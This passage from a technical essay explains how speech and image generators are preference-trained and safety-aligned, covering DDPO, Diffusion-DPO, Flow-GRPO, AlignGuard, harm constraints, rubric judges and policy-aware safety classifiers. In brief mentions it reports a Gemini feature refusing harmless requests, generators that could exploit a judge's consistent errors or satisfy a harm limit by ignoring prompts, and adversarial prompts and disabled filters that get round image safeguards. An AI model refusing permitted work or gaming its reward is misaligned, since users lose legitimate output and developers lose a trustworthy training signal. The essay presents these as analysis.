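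In a listening test by Zhang and colleagues, six people judged which version of each speech item sounded more natural and closer to the sample voice. They chose the DPO-trained versions over the original more often than the reverse, and the third round did better than the first. *Align-SLM* (2024) tested a model that continues a spoken passage without using text. A language model supplied the training preferences by judging transcripts. Listeners rated the continuations as more meaningful after preference training, and even more meaningful than the real ones, perhaps because those came from audiobooks and relied on earlier chapters. The newer study by Vu and colleagues relied on word error rate, speaker similarity and a predicted quality score, so it doesn't show whether people would hear an improvement. None of these experiments tested whether the tone suited the occasion.

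### Diffusion models: treating each step as an action

A diffusion model turns pure noise into a clean image through a series of steps, $x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_0$. Countless different series can end at the same image. The probability of generating that image is the sum of the probabilities of all these series, which nobody can compute.

A single step is much easier. In the usual samplers, the generator predicts an average value for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and the sampler draws from a bell curve around it:

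$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\; \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the generator's prediction, $\sigma_t$ is the curve's spread at step $t$, which is fixed in advance, and $I$ means that every pixel gets independent noise.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on these single steps. It is known as DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimisation. They treat the generator as a player that makes $T$ moves. The situation at each move consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The move is the choice of the next picture, and the reward arrives only at the end, when a reward function scores the finished image. The direction in which to change the generator's weights $\theta$ is then

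$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_0, c)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $r(x_0, c)$ is the score of the finished picture, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over pictures that the current generator has made.

Suppose that, for one pixel at one step, the generator predicts 0.50, the spread is 0.1 and the sampler draws 0.60. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the prediction is $(0.60 - 0.50)/0.1^2 = 10$. Training moves the prediction up towards 0.60 if the finished picture receives a reward of +1, and down, away from 0.60, if it receives −1. Repeating this over many pictures makes the draws that tend to precede good pictures more likely.

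The formula holds only for pictures that the current weights produced, so the developer would need new pictures after every update. To use a batch for more than one update, Black and colleagues multiply each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. They also limit how far the weights can move between batches.

DDPO can use any reward function that returns a number, because it needs only the function's output. Black and colleagues demonstrated this with the size of the compressed image file, which users can't ask for in a prompt because captions rarely mention it. They also used a predictor of aesthetic quality trained on 176,000 human ratings. An earlier approach retrained the generator on its own pictures, giving more weight to high-scoring ones, but it used the ordinary denoising loss, which only approximates a picture's log-probability.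 DDPO uses the exact probability of each denoising step, and it worked better in their experiments.

### Diffusion-DPO: comparing denoising errors

DDPO needs a reward model and new images throughout training. In 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO, an alternative that learns directly from a fixed set of preference pairs.

It starts from the same bell curve. The trained generator and its starting version use the same spread, so in the ratio of their probabilities for one step everything cancels except the squared errors:

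$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} = \frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The DPO loss uses the left side, which is positive when the trained generator predicts the actual next picture more closely than the starting version does. So, roughly speaking, a generator makes a picture more likely by getting better at denoising it.

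One obstacle remains. A preference pair contains two finished pictures and no record of the steps that led to them. Diffusion-DPO makes up for this by adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to a finished picture, as in ordinary diffusion training, and asking the generator to predict the noise. It also picks one random step at a time instead of adding up all of them. Write the denoising error as

$$e_\theta(x) = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2,$$

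where $x_t$ is picture $x$ with noise added up to step $t$ and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of that noise. The loss, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, state in nearly this form, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\big(e_\theta(x^w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^w)\big) - \big(e_\theta(x^l) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^l)\big)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

As before, $x^w$ is the chosen picture, $x^l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the error of the frozen starting version, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to a difference in errors. The average is over pairs, steps and random noise.

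Suppose that both errors start at 0.10 and $\beta$ is 25. The loss is 0.69. If training lowers the error on the chosen picture to 0.08 and raises the error on the rejected one to 0.12, the loss drops to 0.31. The loss also drops to 0.31 if the errors rise to 0.11 and 0.15, even though the generator has become worse at both pictures. This is a different form of the weakness that Vu and colleagues measured in speech.

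Diffusion-DPO needs fewer resources than DDPO because it can train on old comparisons, but those may not include the mistakes that the generator starts making during training. DDPO trains on the generator's current outputs, so it can correct new mistakes if its reward model detects them.

### Flow-GRPO: rewarding the better half of a group

Flow-matching models, which have replaced older diffusion models in many leading image and video generators, pose a further difficulty. Their usual sampler follows the predicted velocity and adds no randomness after the initial noise. Each noisy picture therefore leads to exactly one next picture, so training has no alternatives to make more or less likely.

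Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put randomness back into the sampler. With a step of size $\Delta$ from time $t$ towards the clean image at time 0, their update is

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\varepsilon.$$

The velocity $v_\theta$ is the generator's usual prediction, $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the noise it started from. The added term removes slightly more of that noise to compensate for the fresh noise, so in theory the distribution of pictures at each stage is the same as with the original sampler. Each step is again a random draw from a bell curve, so the reasoning behind DDPO applies.

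The second part of the method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), came from language models. The generator makes a group of $G$ pictures for the same prompt, and each picture's reward counts only in comparison with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The number $A_i$ is the picture's advantage. For prompts about counting, the team's reward is one minus the ratio of the counting error to the correct count. For example, a prompt might ask for four giraffes, and the four pictures in its group might show 4, 3, 3 and 1 giraffes.

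| Giraffes in the picture | Reward | Reward minus the mean (0.6875) | Advantage (divided by 0.272) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.3125 | +1.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.0625 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.0625 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.4375 | −1.61 |

Training makes the steps that produced the first three pictures more likely and those that produced the last one less likely. Two of the first three are wrong, but they scored above the group's average. If all four had shown three giraffes, every difference from the mean would be zero, and the generator would learn nothing about counting from the group.

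The full objective applies the advantage to every step:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right].$$

Here $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of step $t$ in picture $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the picture. The clip function keeps this ratio within a small distance $\delta$ of 1, which removes the incentive for large updates. The KL penalty is easy to compute because for two bell curves of equal spread it equals the squared distance between the new and original velocities times a known factor.

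The Flow-GRPO team applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with a separate training run for each of three rewards.

| Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval, a test set) | 63% | 95% |
| Correct lettering on signs | 59% | 92% |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

Some of the first gain carries over to new cases. After training on pictures of two to four objects, the generator drew the right number 48% of the time when asked for five or six, up from 13%. Using 10 denoising steps per picture during training instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times faster without reducing the final reward.

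The KL penalty kept image quality from falling sharply when the generator was trained for GenEval. On a learned measure of image quality, the original generator scored 4.07. It scored 4.01 after training with the penalty and 2.77 after training without it, although both versions reached 95% on GenEval. Training took longer with the penalty.

A program can check object counts and lettering because they have right answers. These results show that the method can greatly improve a generator's results on a reliable score, but they don't provide such a score for contempt. Speech generators that use flow matching can also be trained with GRPO. Flow-GRPO describes F5R-TTS, a method from around the same time in which the generator predicts both a mean and a spread for the velocity. This gives each step the randomness it needs, but the developer first has to retrain the generator to predict both.

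### Training on safe and unsafe pairs

Liu, Chen and colleagues applied the Diffusion-DPO loss to safety. Their method, first called SafetyDPO and later AlignGuard, needs no human labels. It begins with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. For each concept, a language model writes unsafe prompts, then rewrites each one to remove the harmful element while changing as little else as possible. The image generator illustrates both versions, producing a pair of similar pictures, one meant to be safe and the other unsafe.

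The safe picture is always chosen, even for the unsafe prompt. This teaches the generator to ignore part of the user's request, which could damage its ability to follow prompts in general. A second loss therefore uses the same two pictures with the safe prompt, which the safe picture matches better.

AlignGuard uses a harmless picture with a similar layout as the chosen picture, which also addresses a problem Dai and colleagues met with video, where a generator has no obvious way to refuse. The team tested two more literal refusals in its place. With a plain black image, 21% of outputs for unsafe prompts were still unsafe, and the quality of ordinary pictures fell sharply. With a warning sign over the unsafe image, 16% of outputs were unsafe, compared with 7% with the matched safe picture.

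The team trained a small set of add-on weights for each of seven harm categories, then merged the sets. For each unit, they used the weights from the set that most often had the strongest response to unsafe prompts. The merged set left 4% to 9% of images unsafe, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single set trained on all the categories together.

The main results for two versions of Stable Diffusion are below. Two automatic classifiers labeled images as safe or unsafe. A lower Fréchet inception distance and a higher CLIP score are better.

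| Generator | Unsafe, on the team's own test prompts | Unsafe, on prompts written by people (I2P) | Fréchet inception distance | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 51% | 36% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| SDXL, original | 49% | 31% | 68.90 | 35.60 |
| SDXL, AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 75.20 | 34.67 |

AlignGuard greatly reduced unsafe images, even on kinds of prompts that the generator had not trained on. It also helped against some deliberate attacks. When the team used four published methods to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, 7% to 12% of the images were unsafe with AlignGuard, compared with 43% to 67% without it. Image quality fell only slightly for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The loss is harder to dismiss for SDXL, the larger and better generator, where the distance rose by more than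 six points.

According to the classifiers in the table, the original generator produced an unsafe image for only about half of the unsafe prompts. If the same was true of the training prompts, many training pairs compared two harmless images, and the generator learned from a noisier contrast than the method's description suggests. Because the labels come from the prompts, the method also depends on a language model's judgment of what is unsafe. It would be hard to apply to the tutor's voice, since removing an offensive word from the text doesn't change a contemptuous delivery.

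### Setting a limit on harm

AlignGuard treats safety as a preference like any other. A different approach keeps helpfulness and harm apart and sets a limit on the second. The form below comes from a method for language models, Safe-RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(c,x)\big] \le d.$$

Here $r$ is a reward model for helpfulness, $h$ is a second model that scores harm, $d$ is the limit and both averages run over the generator's own outputs. To train with it, the developer turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable weight $\lambda$:

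$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x) - \lambda\,(h(c,x) - d)\big].$$

Training updates the generator's weights to increase this quantity. It also raises $\lambda$ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when harm is below the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows a training run in which $\lambda$ rose at first, then fell once the model met the limit.

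Suppose the tutoring app can read a sentence in a lively way, which scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm because it tends to sound mocking, or in a plain way, which scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. Average harm must not exceed 0.1. If we ignore the KL penalty, the lively reading is always the better choice for any fixed $\lambda$ below 1, so average harm is 1, ten times the limit. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the plain reading always wins, which brings harm down to 0 but helpfulness down to 1. The best mixture within the limit uses the lively reading one time in ten and has an average helpfulness of 1.1.

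*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) found the same pattern in two families of language models. When the weight on harm was too small, the models exceeded the limit, and when it was too large, they needlessly lost helpfulness. This is a good reason to choose a limit and find the weight during training. A limit is also easier to explain to a colleague or a regulator than the weight $\lambda$, whose meaning depends on the scales of two reward models.

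In this example, a generator that mocks one child in ten satisfies the limit, because the limit applies to average harm. A developer who wants no output above a certain level of harm needs a different rule, or a check on each output. The limit also applies only to harm as the model $h$ measures it.

All three papers are about language models. Dai and colleagues combined their two video reward models with fixed weights, and harmlessness hardly changed. An adjustable weight on harmlessness, which would have kept rising until the measured harm came down, might have worked better. It might also have produced a generator that meets the limit on harm by ignoring its prompts.

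### One score for a whole clip

All of the methods so far give a whole output one score, without identifying which parts were good or bad. Suppose the tutor's contemptuous sentence lasts two seconds and the drawn-out "really" takes up 0.6 seconds. In the codec that Cai and colleagues use, the clip is 43 frames, or 430 numbers, and "really" accounts for about 130 of them. When a listener rejects the clip, the DPO loss pushes down the probability of all 430, even though about 70% of them encode sounds that might have been fine.

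A single score also covers every region of a picture and every step of making it. DDPO and Diffusion-DPO, for example, both score whole samples. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage, although some steps settle the layout and others only the fine detail. Winata and colleagues list more than 50 preference-tuning methods in their survey and mark only two as using rewards for individual tokens, both for text.

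Whole-clip scores still work, as the results above show. Sounds that aren't at fault appear in both chosen and rejected clips, so over enough pairs the mistaken corrections to them largely cancel. Averaging out these mistakes takes extra comparisons, and rare faults may never appear often enough for training to correct them.

The direct remedy is to give each token $i$ its own weight $w_i$ in the sum that the DPO loss uses:

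$$\sum_i w_i \log \frac{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}.$$

Ordinary DPO has $w_i = 1$ everywhere. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) concentrates the loss on problematic segments and leaves out tokens the generator already handles well. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward* (2025) takes its finer signal from a speech recogniser.

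*AlignDPO* (2026) aims to stop speech generators from stalling or losing their place in the text. A separate program matches the sounds in each recording to the words, and the method ranks the recordings by how confident the match is and how many sounds last at least twice as long as normal. An extra loss term trains the generator to move through the text in order. This term applies only to the preferred recordings, so that the generator does not learn from the timing of bad ones.

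For images, the bell curve in DDPO treats every pixel separately, so the log-probability of a step is already a sum over pixels. A developer can replace the single reward with a reward $r_k$ for each pixel $k$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_k r_k\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1,k} \mid x_t, c)\right].$$

*Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) lets the reward vary within an image. If a picture is fine except for a weapon in one corner, the negative reward can go to that corner alone. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) instead addresses how to divide credit among denoising steps.

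All of this requires someone or something to locate the fault. A speech recogniser can find a mispronounced word because the correct text is known, and an object detector can find the weapon. Contempt is harder to locate because it lies in the relation between the words. The drawn-out "really" would sound warm if the other words were lively, so a reward for that one word could penalise the wrong thing. Cideron and colleagues found a similar problem in music, where their reward model became less accurate when given only a few seconds of a clip.

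People could mark the moment when a voice turns unkind, but that takes longer than choosing between two clips. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (2026) reports that existing preference methods for speech mostly target the quality of the whole utterance or the understanding of speech, and that the match between a system's intended meaning and how it sounds has received little attention. Methods that judge smaller parts of an utterance have so far mainly targeted faults that a program can detect, such as stalls and wrong words.

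## Writing the standard down and letting a model judge

A preference label records which reading of the tutor's sentence a listener chose, but not why. A developer can instead write the reason down as a rule, such as "praise for a child must not sound mocking". Parents, colleagues and regulators can read the rule, argue about it and suggest a better one. If the developer changes the wording, a judge model can apply the new version to a million clips without new labels.

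The idea comes from work on language models. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which replaced human labels about harm with a short list of written principles. A language model criticised its own answers using a principle, rewrote them and trained on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and those comparisons were used to train a reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

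For images, the judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Audio-language models do the same for sound. Liu and colleagues present feedback from such models mainly as a way to avoid costly human labels. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, warn that the models' quality and bias remain central concerns.

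In principle, one policy can cover every modality. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists six kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit material, and applies its policies across modalities. None of the six clearly covers kind words spoken with contempt. The makers of a tutoring app would have to add a rule about tone before any judge could enforce it.

### From a policy to a reward

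Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, found that models are unreliable at judging whether an image breaks a policy when the whole policy is pasted into the prompt. They generated about 1,400 images, half of which broke one of 14 rules about sex and gore, while the other half came close. With all the rules in one prompt, a judge with 34 billion parameters was right 66.6% of the time and one with 76 billion was right 85.5%. The team's own procedure, CLUE, raised these figures to 86.2% and 94.8%.

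CLUE uses CLIP to discard rules that have little to do with the image, then checks the remaining rules one at a time. A language model splits each rule into simple conditions. For the rule against fatal injuries, the judge decides whether a person or animal is visible, whether the body has bloody injuries, and whether those injuries seem about to cause death. The image breaks the rule only if it meets every condition.

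For each condition $q$, CLUE turns the judge's answer about image $x$ into a score:

$$s(x,q) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, q)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid x, q) + P(\text{No} \mid x, q)}.$$

A cutoff of 0.5 works badly because judges are biased towards "no" on questions about rare events, whatever the image shows. CLUE therefore also scores the same question without the image and compares the two scores. If the score is 0.40 with the image and 0.10 without it, the image has raised it fourfold, so CLUE runs further checks instead of accepting "no". If those are inconclusive, the model reasons through the question at length.

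CLUE also has a language model rewrite vague rules. One rule prohibited pictures of people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way", and the judge applied it correctly to 74% of test images. When the rule set a limit of 90 degrees instead, accuracy rose to 98%.

That result shows that the judge can apply the new rule, but not that the rule prohibits the right pictures. A more precise rule is easier to enforce but may be a worse rule. This one would often prohibit pictures of synchronised swimmers. Another rewritten rule bans any image of two people lying on a bed and touching, which includes a mother with her newborn baby.

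To train a generator, the developer needs a number for each output. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, covering such things as the number of objects, their colours and any lettering. The same model then checked every image against this rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the image met:

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i,$$

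where $y_i$ is 1 if the image fully meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward raised the score of FLUX.1 Dev, an open image generator, from 81.2% to 89.7% on the GenEval test. The best of six other rewards reached 85.2%, and a reward model trained on human preferences slightly lowered the score. When ten people checked 1,000 of the criteria, they agreed with o4-mini's verdicts 94.8% of the time. Most such criteria have answers that anyone can see in the picture, which makes this a favourable case for a judge model.

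Equal weights are a poor choice for safety. If only one of ten questions concerns safety, an image that fails it loses a tenth of its reward, the same as an image with a hat of the wrong colour. *WeLM-Image* (2026), which describes a newer image generator, weights criteria by importance. A model writes each rubric before seeing any image, drawing on a curated pool of criteria, so that the same standard applies to every image for a prompt. The judge then compares all the images for that prompt together and gives evidence for each decision.

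### A rubric for a distressed caller

Suppose a speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces audio directly, answers a helpline. A caller says through tears, "I've lost my job and I can't pay the rent." The content policy requires replies to distressed callers to be kind and unhurried and to let the caller finish. A developer might turn it into four questions:

| Aspect | Question | Evidence | Weight |
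|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Does the reply acknowledge the caller's trouble before giving advice? | Transcript of both speakers | 1 |
| Tone | Does the voice sound concerned, without boredom, cheerfulness or mockery? | Audio of both speakers | 3 |
| Pace | Is the reply slower than 150 words a minute? | Timing of each word | 1 |
| Interruption | Does the reply start only after the caller has finished? | Timing of both speakers | 1 |

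The judge gets the transcript for one question and the audio for another because kind words could otherwise raise the score of a cold voice. *WavAlign* (2026), a method for training spoken dialogue models, similarly has its judge score meaning from the transcript alone and delivery from the audio alone. Top marks for delivery require a tone that fits the context.

A reply that passes everything except tone scores 3/6, or 0.50, while one that passes everything except pace scores 5/6, or 0.83. With equal weights, both would score 0.75, and training would penalize a bored voice no more than a hasty one.

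A program can answer the questions about pace and interruption from the timings, though not always sensibly. It would count a murmured "mm-hm" while the caller is crying as an interruption, and a very slow reply can sound patronising. The developer would have to listen to some replies and revise the rules.

Tone needs a judge model, and its mistakes weaken the training signal. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge answers the tone question correctly, whether the voice is concerned or bored. Between two replies that differ only in tone, the average gap in reward is

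$$\tfrac{3}{6}\,(2a - 1).$$

A perfect judge gives a gap of 0.5, a judge that is right 70% of the time gives 0.2, and a coin toss gives zero. If the mistakes are random, training on more replies averages them out. More replies won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as mistaking a clean recording for a kind-sounding one, and the generator may learn to exploit it.

A single question about overall quality is a poor substitute for the four questions. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) includes a deliberately underspecified prompt of this kind, under which a clip scores 1 if it sounds completely natural and 0 if it has any fault, minor or severe. The tutor's kind and contemptuous recordings could both score 1. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) advises against relying on a judge's rating of "overall fidelity" alone, partly because the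 judge used a three-point scale and the human raters used a five-point one.

### Image judges that take the policy as input

Some developers train a smaller model specifically to judge safety and give it the policy along with each image. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) uses a policy with nine categories, each with a list of what an image may show and a list of what it may not. Users can move an item from one list to the other, for example to allow cannabis in a country where it is legal. The judge returns a rating, a category and a reason.

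On 824 test cases, the larger version of LlavaGuard reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) of 90.8%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, reached 72.9%, and the model the team started from reached 60.8%.

To test whether the judge followed changes in the policy, Helff and colleagues took unsafe images and edited the policy to permit whatever was wrong with them, so the correct answer became "safe". The combined score they report implies that LlavaGuard got about 89% of these cases right. A judge that calls everything safe would get all of them right, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision came close to doing this. It caught fewer than 1% of unsafe images and, by the same calculation, got essentially every edited-policy case right. LlavaGuard's result is more meaningful because it also caught 91% of unsafe images, but the test covers only changes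 that make a policy more lenient.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a similar four-billion-parameter judge from Google. It takes one policy and one image and returns the probability that the image breaks the policy. Each developer chooses how high that probability must be before they act. Gemini labelled the training images using the written policies and a few examples, so Google avoided large-scale human labelling.

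Google tested ShieldGemma 2 on about 500 synthetic images per policy. It also ran LlavaGuard on the same images, once with Google's policy text and once with LlavaGuard's own. Precision is the share of flagged images that broke the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Policy | ShieldGemma 2: precision / recall | ShieldGemma 2: F1 | LlavaGuard with Google's text: F1 | LlavaGuard with its own text: F1 |
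|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6% / 89.7% | 88.6% | 80.0% | 63.0% |
| Dangerous content | 95.6% / 91.9% | 93.7% | 85.8% | 80.3% |
| Violence and gore | 80.3% / 90.4% | 85.0% | 57.0% | 53.8% |

The images came from Google's data pipeline, which gives ShieldGemma 2 an advantage. The LlavaGuard columns are more interesting because only the instructions changed. The correct answers followed Google's policy, so a judge that uses its instructions should do better with Google's version. LlavaGuard improved by 17 points on sexual content but by only three on violence. With either version, it flagged every violent image and many images that Google's policy allowed.

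*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, pairing 265 images with varying policies to make 2,000 cases. For instance, a nude picture might be acceptable in a medical course but not on a family site. All but three of the images should be allowed in some cases and blocked in others, so a judge can't do well by recognising "unsafe" pictures.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
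| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the team's own judge | 78.1% |
| People | 89.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 performed at about chance, but Google built it to check one policy at a time, and each of these cases combined seven. The team trained its own judge on matched cases, in which one policy allowed an image and another blocked it, with a loss that pushed the "unsafe" score higher under the blocking policy. This judge reached 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had trained on but only 69.9% on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3%. So a specially trained judge may need more training when the policy changes, which written rules were supposed to avoid.

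Piao, Yan and colleagues (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026) had already found that judges trained under one policy did far worse under others. Their five test policies ranged from one that allowed every image in the set to one that prohibited a kiss. They proposed training judges by reinforcement learning on policy-specific answers, but a judge trained this way scored only 53.4% in Song and colleagues' test.

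### How well audio judges agree with people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether models can judge synthetic speech as people do, in *SpeechJudge*. They had 69 professional raters in China compare 99,000 pairs of clips in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. Two raters chose the more natural-sounding clip in each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. The raters for a pair all agreed about half the time, and less often when the speech was expressive.

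For the test, the researchers chose 1,000 pairs in which the raters had unanimously preferred one clip. This avoids the frequent disagreement between raters that made the image reward models' accuracy hard to interpret. On these pairs, a perfect judge could score close to 100%, and guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | All pairs | Expressive speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lower word error rate | 57.9% | 57.0% |
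| GPT-4o Audio | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the pairs | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM, the specially trained judge | 77.2% | 76.0% |
| SpeechJudge-GRM, majority of ten answers | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The specially trained judge began as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that scored 60.6%. It first learned to imitate Gemini's written explanations for pairs where Gemini and the raters agreed. It then trained on the pairs Gemini had got wrong, with a reward of 1 for matching the raters and −1 otherwise.

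The training clearly worked, but even with ten votes, the judge was wrong about one in five pairs on which people had been unanimous. It sometimes rated a clean but robotic voice above a lively one with a little noise. A helpline that trained on its scores might end up with clear but lifeless speech.

The researchers also used the judge to train a new speech generator. When the judge scored fresh samples during training, listeners rated the result 0.25 points (±0.09) more natural than the original on a comparison scale. Training directly on the human-labelled pairs gave an improvement of 0.16 points (±0.08). The two ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that training with the judge works better than training on the labels it learned from, but good evidence that the judge's scores are usable.

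A model that can judge whether speech sounds natural may still fail to recognise contempt. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested this with recordings much like the tutor's. The transcript stayed fixed while the emotion, the prosody or the timing of the emotional shift changed, so a judge had to use the sound to choose the right reply. Judges from the Gemini and GPT families, as well as open models, often did better when they were given contrasting cases side by side than when they judged a single case, as they would in ordinary use. Judges with similar accuracy also failed for different reasons, since a judge can miss the emotion, or recognise it and still choose the wrong reply.

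Experiments with other judges suggest that the problem is mostly perception. *GSRM* (2026) concludes that leading speech models reason well enough to judge naturalness but don't reliably pick up fine vocal cues from raw audio. As one remedy, it explores having a program measure the acoustic features and pass the measurements to a text model. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested audio models as judges of the safety of spoken conversations. Some still responded to the delivery when masking had made the words unintelligible, but whether this sensitivity improved their verdicts depended on the model.

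*DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a test of generated conversations between several speakers, reports one of the year's best results. Its judge agreed with the raters' majority verdict 81.6% of the time on how naturally the speakers interacted. Across the six qualities tested, agreement went as low as 65.9%. These figures are not comparable with those from SpeechJudge, because the scoring gave half credit when only the judge or only the raters called a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

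*SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On 416 pairs of spoken responses, rankings based on a model's verdicts closely matched rankings based on people's. Errors on individual clips can cancel out in a ranking, so a model that passes this test is good enough for choosing between two speech systems, but not for deciding whether one particular reply to a distressed caller was kind.

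### A rule applied where it did not fit

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people. Users had asked for German soldiers from 1943 and received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not accounted for prompts where that was clearly wrong. The model had also begun refusing some harmless requests.

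The aim was reasonable for a prompt such as "someone walking a dog", which leaves the person's appearance open. The mistake was applying it to a prompt that didn't. A rubric could easily contain the same mistake if it included the question "Does the picture show people of different ethnic backgrounds?" for every prompt. A more accurate judge would only reward the wrong pictures more consistently. The question should apply only to prompts that don't specify a group, place or period.

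Supporters of written standards can reply that explicit rules make such errors easier to find and correct. Feng and colleagues argue that a rubric lets developers inspect and adjust each thing they reward. In their own experiments, training made their smallest generator slightly worse at counting. They traced this to o4-mini, which miscounted overlapping zebras and tangled bicycles in poor pictures. A single preference score would have given them much less information about the cause. Cideron and colleagues, for instance, could only partly explain what their music reward model had learned.

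I find this reply convincing for separate yes-or-no answers, which a person can check against the output.

A judge's written explanations may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call their judge's explanations only "moderately faithful", and they did not have people verify them on a large scale. Google's post about Gemini did not include the wording of any instruction, so outsiders could not check the diagnosis. Correcting a rule changes only the judge's future verdicts, so the developer still has to retrain any generator that learned from the old rule.

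## Removing unwanted content from the model itself

A judge model has to assess every output and will get some wrong. If the generator cannot produce a kind of content at all, no judge has to check for it.

This argument is strongest for open-weight generators, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download and run. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) points out that users could easily disable it because the code was public too. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can add or change filters at any time, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights.

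A developer can filter the data before training, steer the generator while it is sampling, or edit the weights after training. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a user who has them can run the generator without it. Preference training on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, as in AlignGuard, also changes the weights.

### Filtering the training data

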